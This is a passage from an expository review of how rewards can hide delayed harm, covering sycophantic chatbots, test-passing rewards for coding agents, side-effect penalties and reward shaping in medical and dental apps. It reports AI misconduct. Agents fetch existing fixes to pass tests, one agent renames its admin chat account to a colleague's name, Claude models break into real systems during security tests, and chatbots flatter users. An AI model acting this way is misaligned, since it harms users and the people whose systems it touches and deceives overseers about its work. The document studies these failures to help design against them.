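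Ibrahim and colleagues found a small effect on what people expected from their friends and family. After 592 participants discussed a personal problem with one of two chatbots, those who had used the sycophantic one expected that it would take more effort to make a confidant understand them. They were also more likely to feel that they had talked about the problem enough. The study did not track whether participants later discussed the problem with a confidant, or how those conversations went.

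Records of real use can show what people tell an assistant, but they often end before the consequences appear. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere, used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of these problems.

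Among conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues also found that those with moderate or severe potential to distort or take over the user's decisions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Training on these ratings could make such conversations more common. This is only a correlation, though, and people may rate more generously when they discuss personal matters. The researchers also found that a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes gave a higher score to the answer with more of this potential.

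The researchers found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had taken actions at odds with their values in 0.018%. Some users sent messages Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, because the researchers examined each conversation separately and a user who regrets a message a month later may never tell the assistant.

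### What three weeks of flattery did

Ibrahim and colleagues ran the longest of these experiments. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks. The researchers chose topics in which the user might be doing something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so that unquestioning support could cause harm.

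| Measure | Sycophantic chatbot compared with the neutral one |
|---|---|
| Preference for advice from friends and family over the chatbot | 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale |
| Satisfaction with real-life social interactions | 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 |
| How much more understood people felt by other people than by the chatbot | 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference |
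| Intellectual humility | No significant difference |
| Emotional well-being | No significant difference |

The effects on advice-seeking and social satisfaction were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Social satisfaction was an exploratory measure, so that result needs confirmation in another experiment. Still, this is better evidence about delayed harm than a single conversation, because the researchers assigned people at random and asked about their lives outside the chat. The effects were not concentrated among people with few social ties, so a developer could not avoid them just by protecting isolated users.

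Throughout the three weeks, participants found the sycophantic chatbot more helpful than the neutral one and felt better after using it. They also felt increasingly understood by it, although it kept no memory of earlier conversations. A developer who asked people after three weeks how much they liked the chatbot would still have picked the sycophantic one.

This is a problem for the plan to reward long-term satisfaction. Measuring approval over a longer period lets the reward cover more, but approval is still a proxy for benefit. In the shopping study, ratings fell because buyers later learned that the television lacked the feature they needed. People who use a sycophantic chatbot receive no such correction, and they cannot see how their friendships would have gone with a neutral one.

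Giving users a choice may not correct the problem either. In another experiment, 500 people tried all three styles of chatbot without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

The three-week experiment, which changed the chatbot's instructions rather than its training, shows what flattery can do to people. Experiments by Liang and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues show how training can produce flattery and deception. None of these studies trained an assistant on real users' approval and then followed those users for weeks.

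Evidence about effects over months is even weaker. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether the effects would grow or level off. They mention surveys in which people who often have personal conversations with AI report more anxiety and depression, but the surveys can't show which came first.

### Well-being as a credit-assignment problem

In an August 2026 position paper, Anderson and colleagues argue that developers should offer at least one mode trained for users' long-term well-being. They treat this as a credit-assignment problem because regret or progress towards a goal shows up late, so training relies instead on plentiful signals such as ratings and continued use.

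One example is a user who keeps asking an assistant whether the person they like has lost interest. Each time, the assistant answers that the person is probably just busy. Any one of these replies may be reasonable, and a rater would probably like it. Over several weeks, though, the replies can keep the user from facing the truth, and rating each reply separately does not penalise that.

Anderson and colleagues suggest several reward signals that could reflect a conversation's later effects on the user. The one requiring the fewest resources would score each reply for qualities that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty. These scores would be proxies too, and researchers would first have to check them against later outcomes. Training a model to predict from part of a conversation how it will turn out would take more resources. The most resource-intensive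 option would be for researchers to wait, ask users about regret or clarity, and reward the conversations that ended better.

Once a platform has recorded such outcomes, comparing whole assistants is much easier than judging individual replies. Suppose a sycophantic assistant lowers social satisfaction by 0.2 standard deviations, as in the three-week experiment. Detecting this with 80% power would take about 390 people in each group. Twelve conversations of at least seven turns contain at least 84 replies. If each reply contributed equally to the effect, a trial that changed only one of them would need about 2.8 million people in each group. A platform can therefore use follow-up surveys to choose between two versions of an assistant long before it has enough data to tell which replies to reward.

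Anderson and colleagues accept that such surveys raise privacy concerns and that the answers may be sparse and biased. Critics may also object that a company should not decide what is good for its users. In response, Anderson and colleagues propose making the mode optional and letting users choose whether the assistant carries out requests, thinks a problem through with them or challenges them. This respects users' choices, but those who most want flattery may be the least likely to choose a mode without it.

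The independence condition from hindsight simulation also applies to real follow-ups. Suppose a user cuts off a friend on an assistant's advice, and the developer asks a month later whether she regrets it. If the assistant has spent that month telling her she was right, she may sincerely answer no. Her answer would come late enough to reflect the harm, but the assistant would have influenced it. It would be harder for the assistant to distort her answer about whether she and her friend are speaking again, but the developer would still need to know whether ending the friendship had been a mistake.

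## What happens when an agent is rewarded for finishing the task?

An assistant mostly produces text, but an agent also edits files, runs commands and sends messages. Its developer can often check the result automatically instead of asking for somebody's opinion. For coding agents, the check is usually a set of tests. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a reward for passing all of them "a standard recipe". The agent gets 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

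*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) explains how to build such a reward from *pull requests* on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A pull request proposes a change to a project, and one that fixes a bug often comes with tests for the fix. The team's software separates the tests from the fix and returns the project to its earlier state. The agent reads a description of the bug and edits the code. When it stops, the software runs the tests and gives the reward. To make sure the tests detect the bug, the team requires them to fail on the old code and pass with the original fix.

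The tests check only the final state of the project, so the reward doesn't depend on how the agent reached it. In about 4% of one Qwen model's training runs, the agent searched for an existing solution, such as the original fix. Those runs passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall.

The tests can also miss harm that the agent leaves behind. Suppose an agent fixes a bug, but copies the same 40 lines into five files, deletes a folder of customer records that it mistook for test data, and emails a progress report to the wrong client. All the tests pass, so the reward is 1. The copied code does no harm until somebody has to change it next month, so only later work would reveal the problem. The records are already gone when the tests run, and a test that checked the folder could detect the loss. No test of the code would detect the email, however long the developer waited, because the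 email has left the computer.

### Agents that build on their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when agents have to keep extending their own programs. It has 36 problems with 196 checkpoints, and each checkpoint adds a requirement. The agents never saw the tests. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files, then extends it to support two more languages, search by code structure, apply automatic fixes and support three further languages. An agent that ties its first version closely to Python will have a lot to rewrite.

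None of the 15 models solved any problem from start to finish. The best model, GPT 5.5, passed every test, including those from earlier checkpoints, at 14.8% of checkpoints. Newer models have overtaken all 15, so the trend within each run is more informative than the scores.

Orlanski and colleagues tracked this trend with a measure called *structural erosion*, which is high when a few complicated functions do most of the work. Each function has a mass:

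mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Complexity here is the number of independent paths through the function, so it rises with every branch. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10.

Suppose a program has one 25-line function with a complexity of 12 and four 9-line functions, each with a complexity of 5. The large function has a mass of 60 and the small ones have 15 each, so erosion is 60/120, or 0.50. If the agent adds the next feature to the large function, raising its complexity to 20 and its length to 36 lines, erosion rises to 0.67. If it writes a fifth small function instead, erosion falls to 0.44.

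Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs. In one of them, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding options to the same function until it grew from 38 lines to 240. Average erosion was 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in 473 Python projects from GitHub. Erosion also rose in 53% of the GitHub projects. The comparison is rough because the agents started from nothing and added a whole feature at each step, whereas the projects' histories include edits of every size.

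Erosion is itself a proxy, since the next programmer cares whether a change works and how long it takes. *SWE-CI* (2026), another benchmark, therefore defines maintainability as whether future changes work correctly. Two later studies compared agent-written and human-written code in this way.

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) started with 1,377 software tasks. For each one, they deleted the bodies of the functions involved and had an agent rewrite them. They kept only versions that passed all the existing tests without already solving the task. An agent then attempted the task twice, once on the agent-written code and once on the human original.

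The four models, which included GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, usually did worse on the agent-written code. Their success rates fell by an average of about 4 percentage points for bug fixes, 6 for new features and 8 for restructuring code. In the 454 cases where only one of the two attempts succeeded, it was the one on the human code 64% of the time. Standard measures of size and complexity mostly did not explain the difference. The clearest signs of trouble were subtle changes, missed by the existing tests, in how the agent's code checked its inputs or handled errors.

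In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five coding systems, each with two models (GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash), on sequences of three tasks from the histories of 50 Python projects. Each system attempted the second and third tasks twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from its own. The table shows how often both the new task's tests and all the earlier ones passed at the end.

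| State of the agent's own earlier code | Comparisons | Success from the developers' code | Success from the agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Already fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

An agent's success rate fell by 14 points when it built on its own work, but only where that work was already failing tests. For the second task in a sequence, this means the agent's first change had failed its own tests, so a reward based on those tests would have been 0. Much of the damage therefore came from work that an end-of-run check would have rejected. In 28% of the failing cases, the agent had not produced a valid change.

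Patel and colleagues found that agents' code that passes its tests was harder to build on than human code, while Pan and colleagues found no significant difference. The size of the tasks may explain the disagreement. In Pan and colleagues' sequences, the developers' own change typically covered 17 lines in one file, whereas Patel and colleagues' largest drop, 13.1 points, came on a benchmark with longer edits across several files. Pan and colleagues' data also don't rule out a small disadvantage. On the new task alone, agents that inherited passing code of their own did 1.1 points worse, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.8 points worse to 1.6 points better. Agents did all the later work in both studies, so neither measured how hard people would find it to build on agents' code.

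### Patches that maintainers would reject

In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers to judge agents' code. Maintainers are the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts. The four reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests.

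The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 points lower with the maintainers than on the tests.

Maintainers rejected some patches because they did not solve the problem or broke other code. Those faults existed when the tests ran, and better tests could have caught them. Maintainers rejected other patches for poor code quality, which mostly matters later. A maintainer who objects to poor quality is predicting that it will make future work harder, much as the kidney specialist in the invented hospital predicts harm from a dose.

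The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review, so METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches.

A developer might reward accepted pull requests instead of passed tests. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) analysed 11,048 closed pull requests by agents, including 717 that the researchers inspected by hand. Only 35.7% of the rejections reflected a clear failure by the agent, and 33.1% had no visible reason. A reward for acceptance would therefore be noisy, partly because of how projects are run.

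### Did the reward cause the poor code?

The studies of maintainability tested finished models, so they can't show whether rewarding test results made the code worse. Models also learn from human code, which has many of the same faults. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence because it compares the same model trained with and without a reward for quality.

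The model, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash, attempted each task 16 times. In one version of the training, every attempt that passed the tests received the same credit. In the other, a second model ranked the passing attempts based on whether the approach suited the problem and whether the changes were precise and necessary, had side effects, and fitted the rest of the code.

Suppose four of the 16 attempts pass. With the test reward alone, each passing attempt gets an advantage of 1 − 4/16 = 0.75. If the ranking gives them weights of 1, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.2, training rescales their advantages to about 1.02, 0.92, 0.86 and 0.20. The total is still 3, but the worst passing attempt's advantage falls from 0.75 to about 0.20.

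Claude Opus 5 scored code from the two versions on 30 tasks, after 28 steps of training. The version trained with rankings averaged 4.03 out of 5, and the test-only version averaged 3.70. The version trained with rankings also passed the tests more often on the DeepSWE benchmark, at 62.2% against 50.2%.

This is good evidence that a test reward fails to prevent poor code and that a direct signal about quality can improve it. It does not show that the test reward caused the poor code, because a gap between two trained models doesn't show whether either got worse during training. The test-only version was also breaking down at the time of the comparison. Its success rate had fallen from 58.5% over the previous eight steps, which could explain some of the gap in quality. Claude Opus 5 also scored the code on the same five criteria the ranking had rewarded. A stronger test would check whether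 other agents or people can change the code more easily.

Prompting experiments suggest that some models can write cleaner code than they usually do. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT 5.5 to avoid a list of bad habits, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21. But the share of checkpoints where it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. A developer who rewarded only passing the tests would have favoured the original prompt. For most of the models tested this way, the prompt also did little to stop the code getting worse from one checkpoint to the next.

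Rewarding quality alone would create the opposite problem. The review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) describes training in which a model learned to write empty code or comments, which scored well for quality. The review found no well-documented study that used a maintainability model as the reward and then measured the result with independent tools.

### Harm outside the code

An agent with access to chat, email or a database can do harm outside its project, whereas bad code at least stays where somebody can find it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. It was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague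 and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

The agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes. Only two of them, renaming the account and messaging the wrong person, changed anything outside the agent. A check at the end of the run would have scored it 0 because it never copied the code. If the colleague had replied with the location and the agent had finished the job, the check would have scored it 1, even though the account would still have had the wrong name.

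Wang and colleagues examined another 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. The error that caused the failure came a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between that error and the visible failure was 67% of the run. In 72% of runs, the agents' record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

Resetting the agents to an earlier point would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. It would not have restored the renamed account, because that change was in the company's system. The evidence is limited because Claude annotated the runs, although Wang and colleagues compared some of its answers with human labels. The study also included only failed runs, so it can't measure how often successful runs leave damage behind, which is where an end-of-run reward is most misleading.

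Agents have also harmed real systems while pursuing a test task. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that Claude models pursued their tasks recklessly when they broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests and discounted evidence that those systems were real. This judgment does not show that the reward's horizon caused the behavior.

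### Charging the agent for lost options

A developer can't write a test for every account an agent might rename or folder it might delete, so some researchers have proposed general penalties for actions that limit what is possible afterwards. These penalties apply during the episode, so nobody has to wait for the harm to appear.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) introduces *relative reachability*, which penalises an agent for making states of the world harder to reach than if it had done nothing. A state's reachability is γ^N if the agent needs N steps to reach it, and 0 if the agent can never reach it. Deleting the only copy of a file reduces the reachability of every state that includes the file to 0.

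*Attainable utility preservation*, from *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), measures an action's side effects in terms of goals instead of states. The designer chooses several extra reward functions, and the agent loses points when an action changes how well it could do on them, compared with doing nothing. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), this made agents cautious but still effective in small grid worlds, even when the extra rewards were random. The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explains that this helps remove incentives to manipulate or preserve particular abilities.

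The *future-task* method, from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna and colleagues, 2020), gives the agent a bonus for leaving later tasks possible. In the simplest version, which *Be Considerate* (2021) sets out, the bonus at the end of an episode is

bonus = β × sum over tasks i of F(i) × Vᵢ(s)

where s is the final state, F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, and β sets how much future tasks matter. Vᵢ(s) is the best return the agent could get on task i from state s. Each task pays 1 for reaching a particular state, and every state is equally likely to be the next goal. The agent also gets the bonus at each earlier step, multiplied by 1 − γ.

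Consider a room with six squares, where a vase stands between the agent and its goal:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Vase | Goal |
| Empty | Empty | Empty |

The agent gets 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 0.1 for each step. It can walk straight through, breaking the vase, or go around through the bottom row. The agent can stand on any of the six squares if the vase is broken, but on only five if it is intact, because stepping on the vase breaks it. That makes 11 possible states, and each has a 1/11 chance of being the next task. With γ = 1, a future task is worth 1 if the agent can still reach that state and 0 if it can't, and only the bonus at the end counts.

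| Route | Steps | Task reward | States the agent can still reach | Total with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the vase | 2 | 0.8 | 6 of 11 | 1.35 |
| Around the vase | 4 | 0.6 | 11 of 11 | 1.60 |

Without the bonus, the agent breaks the vase to save two steps, but with it, going around is better whenever β is above 0.44. The designer doesn't have to mention the vase, and the loss counts immediately, even if the owner doesn't come home for a week.

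In the simplest version, the agent can earn a larger bonus by stopping the owner from throwing the vase away. Krakovna and colleagues deal with this by comparing the agent's behaviour with a baseline, such as doing nothing, so that the agent gets no credit for keeping options that would have disappeared anyway.

These methods work better for some of the coding agent's harms than for others. They would penalise deleting the customer records, because the agent can't bring them back. They could also penalise clumsy code if the discount factor γ is below 1, because future changes that take longer are then worth less. At γ = 0.99, the value of a change falls from 0.90 to 0.82 if it takes 20 steps instead of 10. The methods would work less well for the misdirected email, because an email to the right client can't be unsent either.

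Nobody can list every state of a company's computers, so a language-model agent needs an approximation. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* extends attainable utility preservation to arbitrary scoring functions, and adjusts the penalty during use to limit the long-run rate of bad outcomes. For coding agents, a developer could also sample real future tasks, as Pan and colleagues did for their evaluation. After each training run, another agent would attempt a few follow-up changes to the finished code, and its success rate would become part of the reward. This would make each run several times more expensive, and the reward would cover only the kinds of change the developer thought to sample.

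### Predicting harm during a run

A separate model can also watch an agent and block actions likely to cause harm later, without changing the agent's reward. In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model, VANGUARD, to do this. At each step, it reads the run so far, writes a short forecast of what will happen next and judges whether the agent can safely continue. In one illustration, an agent is about to update a graphics driver so that it can train a model. The guard should flag the update because it would break 3D-graphics software that the agent set up earlier, even though updating a driver looks harmless.

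Xiong and colleagues trained the guard on 75,180 examples from simulated runs. They cut each run at a decision point, and GPT-5.5 labelled the first part for safety and summarised the rest. They rewarded the guard's forecasts for matching what happened next and for leading to correct safety judgements. Weighting the two equally worked best.

The table shows how often attacks or other dangerous test cases led the agent to do harm.

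| Benchmark | No guard | Best of six other defences | VANGUARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 16.6% | 6.2% | 5.4% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 29.3% | 10.2% | 6.8% |
| AgentLAB | 28.8% | 12.3% | 8.8% |
| LPS-Bench | 84.2% | 32.3% | 7.5% |

The largest improvement was on LPS-Bench, which tests whether computer-use agents plan long tasks safely. The guard's rate there was 7.5% when it wrote a forecast before judging and 16.3% when it did not. The rate was 5.3% when the guard saw what actually happened next, so better forecasts could bring only a small further gain on this benchmark.

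A guard that blocked almost everything would also score well in this table. Xiong and colleagues checked for that on AgentDojo, where the agent completed 68% of harmless tasks both with and without VANGUARD. They don't report this figure for LPS-Bench, so part of the improvement there may come from blocking harmless tasks.

The guard also learned from what happened later in the same simulated run, so it may recognise a driver update that will break other software an hour later. But its training gives it little information about harm that appears after the run ends, such as missing customer records that nobody looks for until the following month.

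## Can intermediate rewards be added without hiding later harm?

Designers of treatment policies often add intermediate rewards, such as points for a fall in lactate, to a single late reward for survival. These speed up learning, but they can change which policy the algorithm learns, because a policy may earn enough of them to offset the reward lost when more patients die.

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a kind of intermediate reward that can't change which policy is best. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, explain how it applies to medical treatment. The designer chooses a *potential*, Φ(s), which gives each state a number for how promising it looks. It could be a forecast of the patient's survival. At each step, training adds

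γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the ordinary reward, where s is the state before the action and s′ the state after it. The policy gains points when the patient starts to look better and loses them when the patient looks worse. This method is *potential-based shaping*.

### Why the best policy stays the same

Over three steps, with the usual discounting, the added rewards come to

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

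The potentials in the middle cancel because each is added once and subtracted once. For an episode of T steps, the total is γ^T × Φ(last state) − Φ(first state).

The first potential depends only on the patient's condition before treatment, so it is the same for every policy. If the designer sets the last potential to 0, shaping lowers every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policy is still the best. Likewise, in any later state s, shaping lowers the value of every action by Φ(s), so the advantage of one dose over another doesn't change.

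For example, suppose survival earns 100 points and death earns 0, with γ = 1. The potential is 100 times the forecast chance of survival, which starts at 70%.

| Step | Forecast after the step | Added reward | Total reward if the patient survives | Total reward if the patient dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dose | 75% | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Second dose | 60% | −15 | −15 | −15 |
| Third dose | 80% | +20 | +20 | +20 |
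| End of episode | Potential set to 0 | −80 | +20 | −80 |
| Sum | | −70 | +30 | −70 |

Survival is still worth 100 points more than death, but the algorithm gets an immediate warning about the second dose. This helps with credit assignment if the forecast is good. If the forecast is poor, the algorithm may attribute the harm to the wrong dose for a while, but the reward at the last step cancels the error in the total.

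Forecasts of death are often inaccurate under a new policy. Riachi and colleagues note that Peng and colleagues' sepsis reward used a forecast learned from patients treated by doctors, whose risk might differ from that of patients treated under the learned policy. If the reward had the form that proper shaping requires, this error could slow learning but would not change the best policy. Neither Peng and colleagues' reward nor Raghu and colleagues' reward for SOFA and lactate has that form, so their errors can change the best policy. According to Riachi and colleagues, an added reward without that form cannot guarantee the same best policy unless the designer knows more about how patients' states change.

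### Shaping can't add a missing harm

Shaping preserves the best policy under the original reward, even if that reward is bad. In the invented hospital, the heavy-handed policy earns 71 points for blood pressure and the cautious one earns 60. A kidney specialist could supply a potential that starts at 50 and falls with kidney damage. By hour 72, it is 20 under the heavy-handed policy and 45 under the cautious one.

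The heavy-handed policy has then lost 30 points for kidney damage, and the cautious one has lost 5. When the episode ends and the potential goes to 0, the heavy-handed policy loses another 20 points and the cautious one another 45. Both have lost 50 in total, so the heavy-handed policy is still 11 points ahead. To change that, the hospital would have to put kidney damage into the original reward. Xu and colleagues, who designed the medR reward, likewise note that the guarantee relies on the original reward, mortality in their case, already defining the ideal behaviour.

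Shaping doesn't fill gaps in the records either. Riachi and colleagues describe an early sepsis policy, trained with penalties for high SOFA scores, that recommended less aggressive treatment for severely ill patients. Its designers suspected that the records contained too few severe cases. Gottesman and colleagues' explanation was that doctors treated these patients aggressively, so the records paired aggressive treatment with the low rewards that come with severe illness. The algorithm had no records of similar patients left untreated, so it could not learn that they might have done worse, and shaping the reward would not have supplied those records.

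### Rewarding how a patient looks at discharge

The cancellation works only if the final potential is set to 0. If the designer keeps the final state's actual potential instead, the policy earns extra reward for how well the patient looks when scoring stops.

In another invented comparison, the potential is 100 times a survival forecast based on blood pressure, and the potential starts at 60. Under the cautious policy, 80% of patients survive to day 90, and the average forecast at hour 72 is 70%. Under the heavy-handed policy, 75% survive to day 90, but the average forecast at hour 72 is 90%.

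| Reward, with γ = 1 | Cautious policy | Heavy-handed policy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points for survival | 80 | 75 |
| Survival plus shaping, last potential set to 0 | 20 | 15 |
| Survival plus shaping, last potential left in | 90 | 105 |
| Shaping alone, last potential left in | 10 | 30 |
| Shaping alone, last potential set to 0 | −60 | −60 |

Leaving in the last potential reverses the ranking, even though the reward still includes survival. This mistake is easy to make with hospital records because the last recorded state includes vital signs like any other, so a program can calculate a forecast from them.

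The exception is an episode that stops only because of a time limit. In that case, the algorithm may add an estimate of the rewards that would have followed, as Pardo and colleagues recommend. If it does, the designer should keep the final state's real potential, because shaping has already lowered the estimate by that amount.

In the bottom two rows, the reward consists only of shaping terms. If the last potential is set to 0, every policy gets the same return, so the algorithm has nothing to learn. If the last potential is left in, the return is the final forecast minus the first one. The policy gets a reward at every step, but it can change the total only through the final forecast.

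Peng and colleagues reward falls in the predicted log-odds of death and give no reward for the final outcome. With γ = 1, the total reward is the log-odds at the start minus the log-odds at the end. Their formula leaves out γ, so if training uses a discount factor below 1, the intermediate forecasts also count a little. Over 18 steps at γ = 0.99, the final forecast has 84% of the weight and the earlier ones share the other 16%. The reward is therefore the same whether a patient with low predicted risk at the last step goes home or dies the next day. Xu and colleagues' medR has a similar limitation, since it adds a treatment penalty to its potential terms but no separate reward for survival.

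### A loop in the lactate reward

An intermediate reward without the shaping form can give a policy net reward for returning to the state where it started. Raghu and colleagues' capped lactate term, −2 × tanh(change in lactate), does this when lactate falls gradually and then jumps back to its original level. The table compares this term with shaping that uses a potential of −1.5 × lactate and γ = 1.

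| Change in lactate | Raghu and colleagues' term | Shaping |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 5 | +1.52 | +1.5 |
| 5 to 4 | +1.52 | +1.5 |
| 4 to 3 | +1.52 | +1.5 |
| 3 to 2 | +1.52 | +1.5 |
| 2 to 6 | −2.00 | −6.0 |
| Sum | +4.09 | 0 |

Survival is worth 30 points more than death in Raghu and colleagues' reward. If we ignore discounting and the SOFA terms, a policy could therefore gain reward from one such loop even if the loop raised the risk of death by 13 percentage points.

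This result comes only from arithmetic on the published formula, and no learned policy is known to exploit the loop. Exploiting it would be hard, because a dosing program would have to raise lactate by 4 points within four hours and then lower it gradually. A more realistic concern is that the formula penalises sudden deterioration too lightly. A 4-point rise is penalised by 2.0 if it happens in one step and by a total of 6.1 if it takes four steps, so a policy could favour a treatment that risks a sudden collapse over one that risks a slow decline.

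Learned policies have exploited loops in games. Riachi and colleagues describe an agent that earned points for hitting targets along a racetrack. The targets reappeared after each hit, so the agent circled one spot and never finished the race. A shaped reward for progress along the track would have given the agent nothing for returning to the same place.

### A cost for tiring the user

Shaping has no effect on an algorithm that maximizes only the immediate reward. When γ is 0, the added reward is −Φ(s), which is the same for every action. To make such an algorithm account for a later harm, the designer has to penalize the action itself.

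Oralytics, a phone app for people at risk of dental disease, uses this approach. Twice a day for 70 days, its algorithm decides whether to send a prompt that encourages the user to brush well. A prompt may help today, but too many can annoy people or teach them to ignore later ones. In *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022) explain why they did not use an algorithm that learns these later effects. Each user provides only 140 decisions, and brushing varies a lot from one session to the next, so there would be too little data. They wrote the later effects into the reward instead:

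reward = Q − C

Q is brushing quality, which is the number of seconds spent brushing minus the seconds spent pressing too hard, up to a maximum of 180. C is 0 if the algorithm sends no prompt. If it sends one,

C = ξ₁ × [B > 111 and A > 0.5] + ξ₂ × [A > 0.8]

Each bracket equals 1 when its condition is true and 0 otherwise. B is the user's average brushing quality over the past week, and A is the share of the past week's decisions that led to a prompt. Both averages give more weight to recent decisions. The researchers chose the thresholds using expert judgement and earlier data, and ξ₁ and ξ₂ set the size of the cost. With both at 100, the costs are:

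| Brushing quality over the past week | Share of decisions that led to a prompt | Cost of another prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 60% | 0 |
| 115 seconds | 60% | 100 |
| 60 seconds | 85% | 100 |
| 115 seconds | 85% | 200 |

Trella and colleagues call the penalty for sending a prompt a "crude proxy" for how much sending it now would worsen the user's future brushing, which an algorithm with a longer horizon would estimate. They use the penalty only in training and still judge the algorithm by brushing quality alone.

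The researchers chose the two weights by simulation. They built simulated users from the brushing records of 13 people. None of these people had received prompts, so the researchers had to assume how much prompts help and how quickly the effect wears off. When a simulated user met either condition in the cost formula, later prompts lost 20%, 50% or all of their effect for at least a week. For each pair of weights, they ran 100 simulated trials with 72 users each.

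Setting both weights to 0 gave the worst results at every level of fatigue, for the average user and for users at the 25th percentile. Higher weights generally worked better when fatigue was stronger. Trella and colleagues planned to set both weights to 100, subject to review.

This is weaker support for the cost than it appears. The simulated users tired of prompts at exactly the thresholds in the cost formula, so the simulation shows that the cost helps if the designers are right about when people tire, but it doesn't test that assumption. *Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2024) describes how the team later retuned the weights for the trial, trying values from 0 to 180. In those simulations, the choice of weights changed average brushing quality by only about one to three seconds per session.

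### What the Oralytics trial found

The trial enrolled 79 people between September 2023 and July 2024. In *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) analysed data from 72 of them to test whether the algorithm had learned anything. For each of 16 types of situation, they simulated the trial 500 times with prompts having no effect in that situation, then compared the results with what the algorithm had learned in the real trial.

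The algorithm learned that a prompt helps in the evening if the user has been brushing poorly, has received few prompts and didn't open the app the day before. It also learned that a prompt doesn't help in the morning if the user has been brushing almost ideally, has received prompts 45% of the time and opened the app the day before. It seemed to have learned that prompts help in a third situation too, but the simulations showed that this was probably chance.

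The trial provides little evidence about the cost term. All participants received the app, according to *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024), and no comparison group used the same algorithm without the cost. Trella and colleagues also left the main health results for a separate analysis.

The penalty probably applied rarely. About three-quarters of the time, the recent share of decisions that led to a prompt was 45% or less, below both thresholds. The penalty may have helped keep prompts infrequent, but the algorithm was also set to send them only about 30% of the time when it predicted no benefit.

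The cost formula counts prompts without regard to their timing, so it treats a late prompt and a well-timed one alike. A late prompt can't improve a brushing session that has already happened, but it may still annoy the user. A reanalysis by Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, found that participants had brushed before the prompt arrived in 47.6% of the half-days in which they both received a prompt and brushed. A follow-up randomised trial, now under way, adjusts the timing to each person's habits.

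### When a limit is safer than a cost

With both weights at 100, the Oralytics penalty almost rules out some prompts, because each would have to add more than 100 seconds of good brushing to be worth sending. But the algorithm could still send one if the expected benefit were large enough. A hard limit removes the action from the list of choices regardless of its expected benefit.

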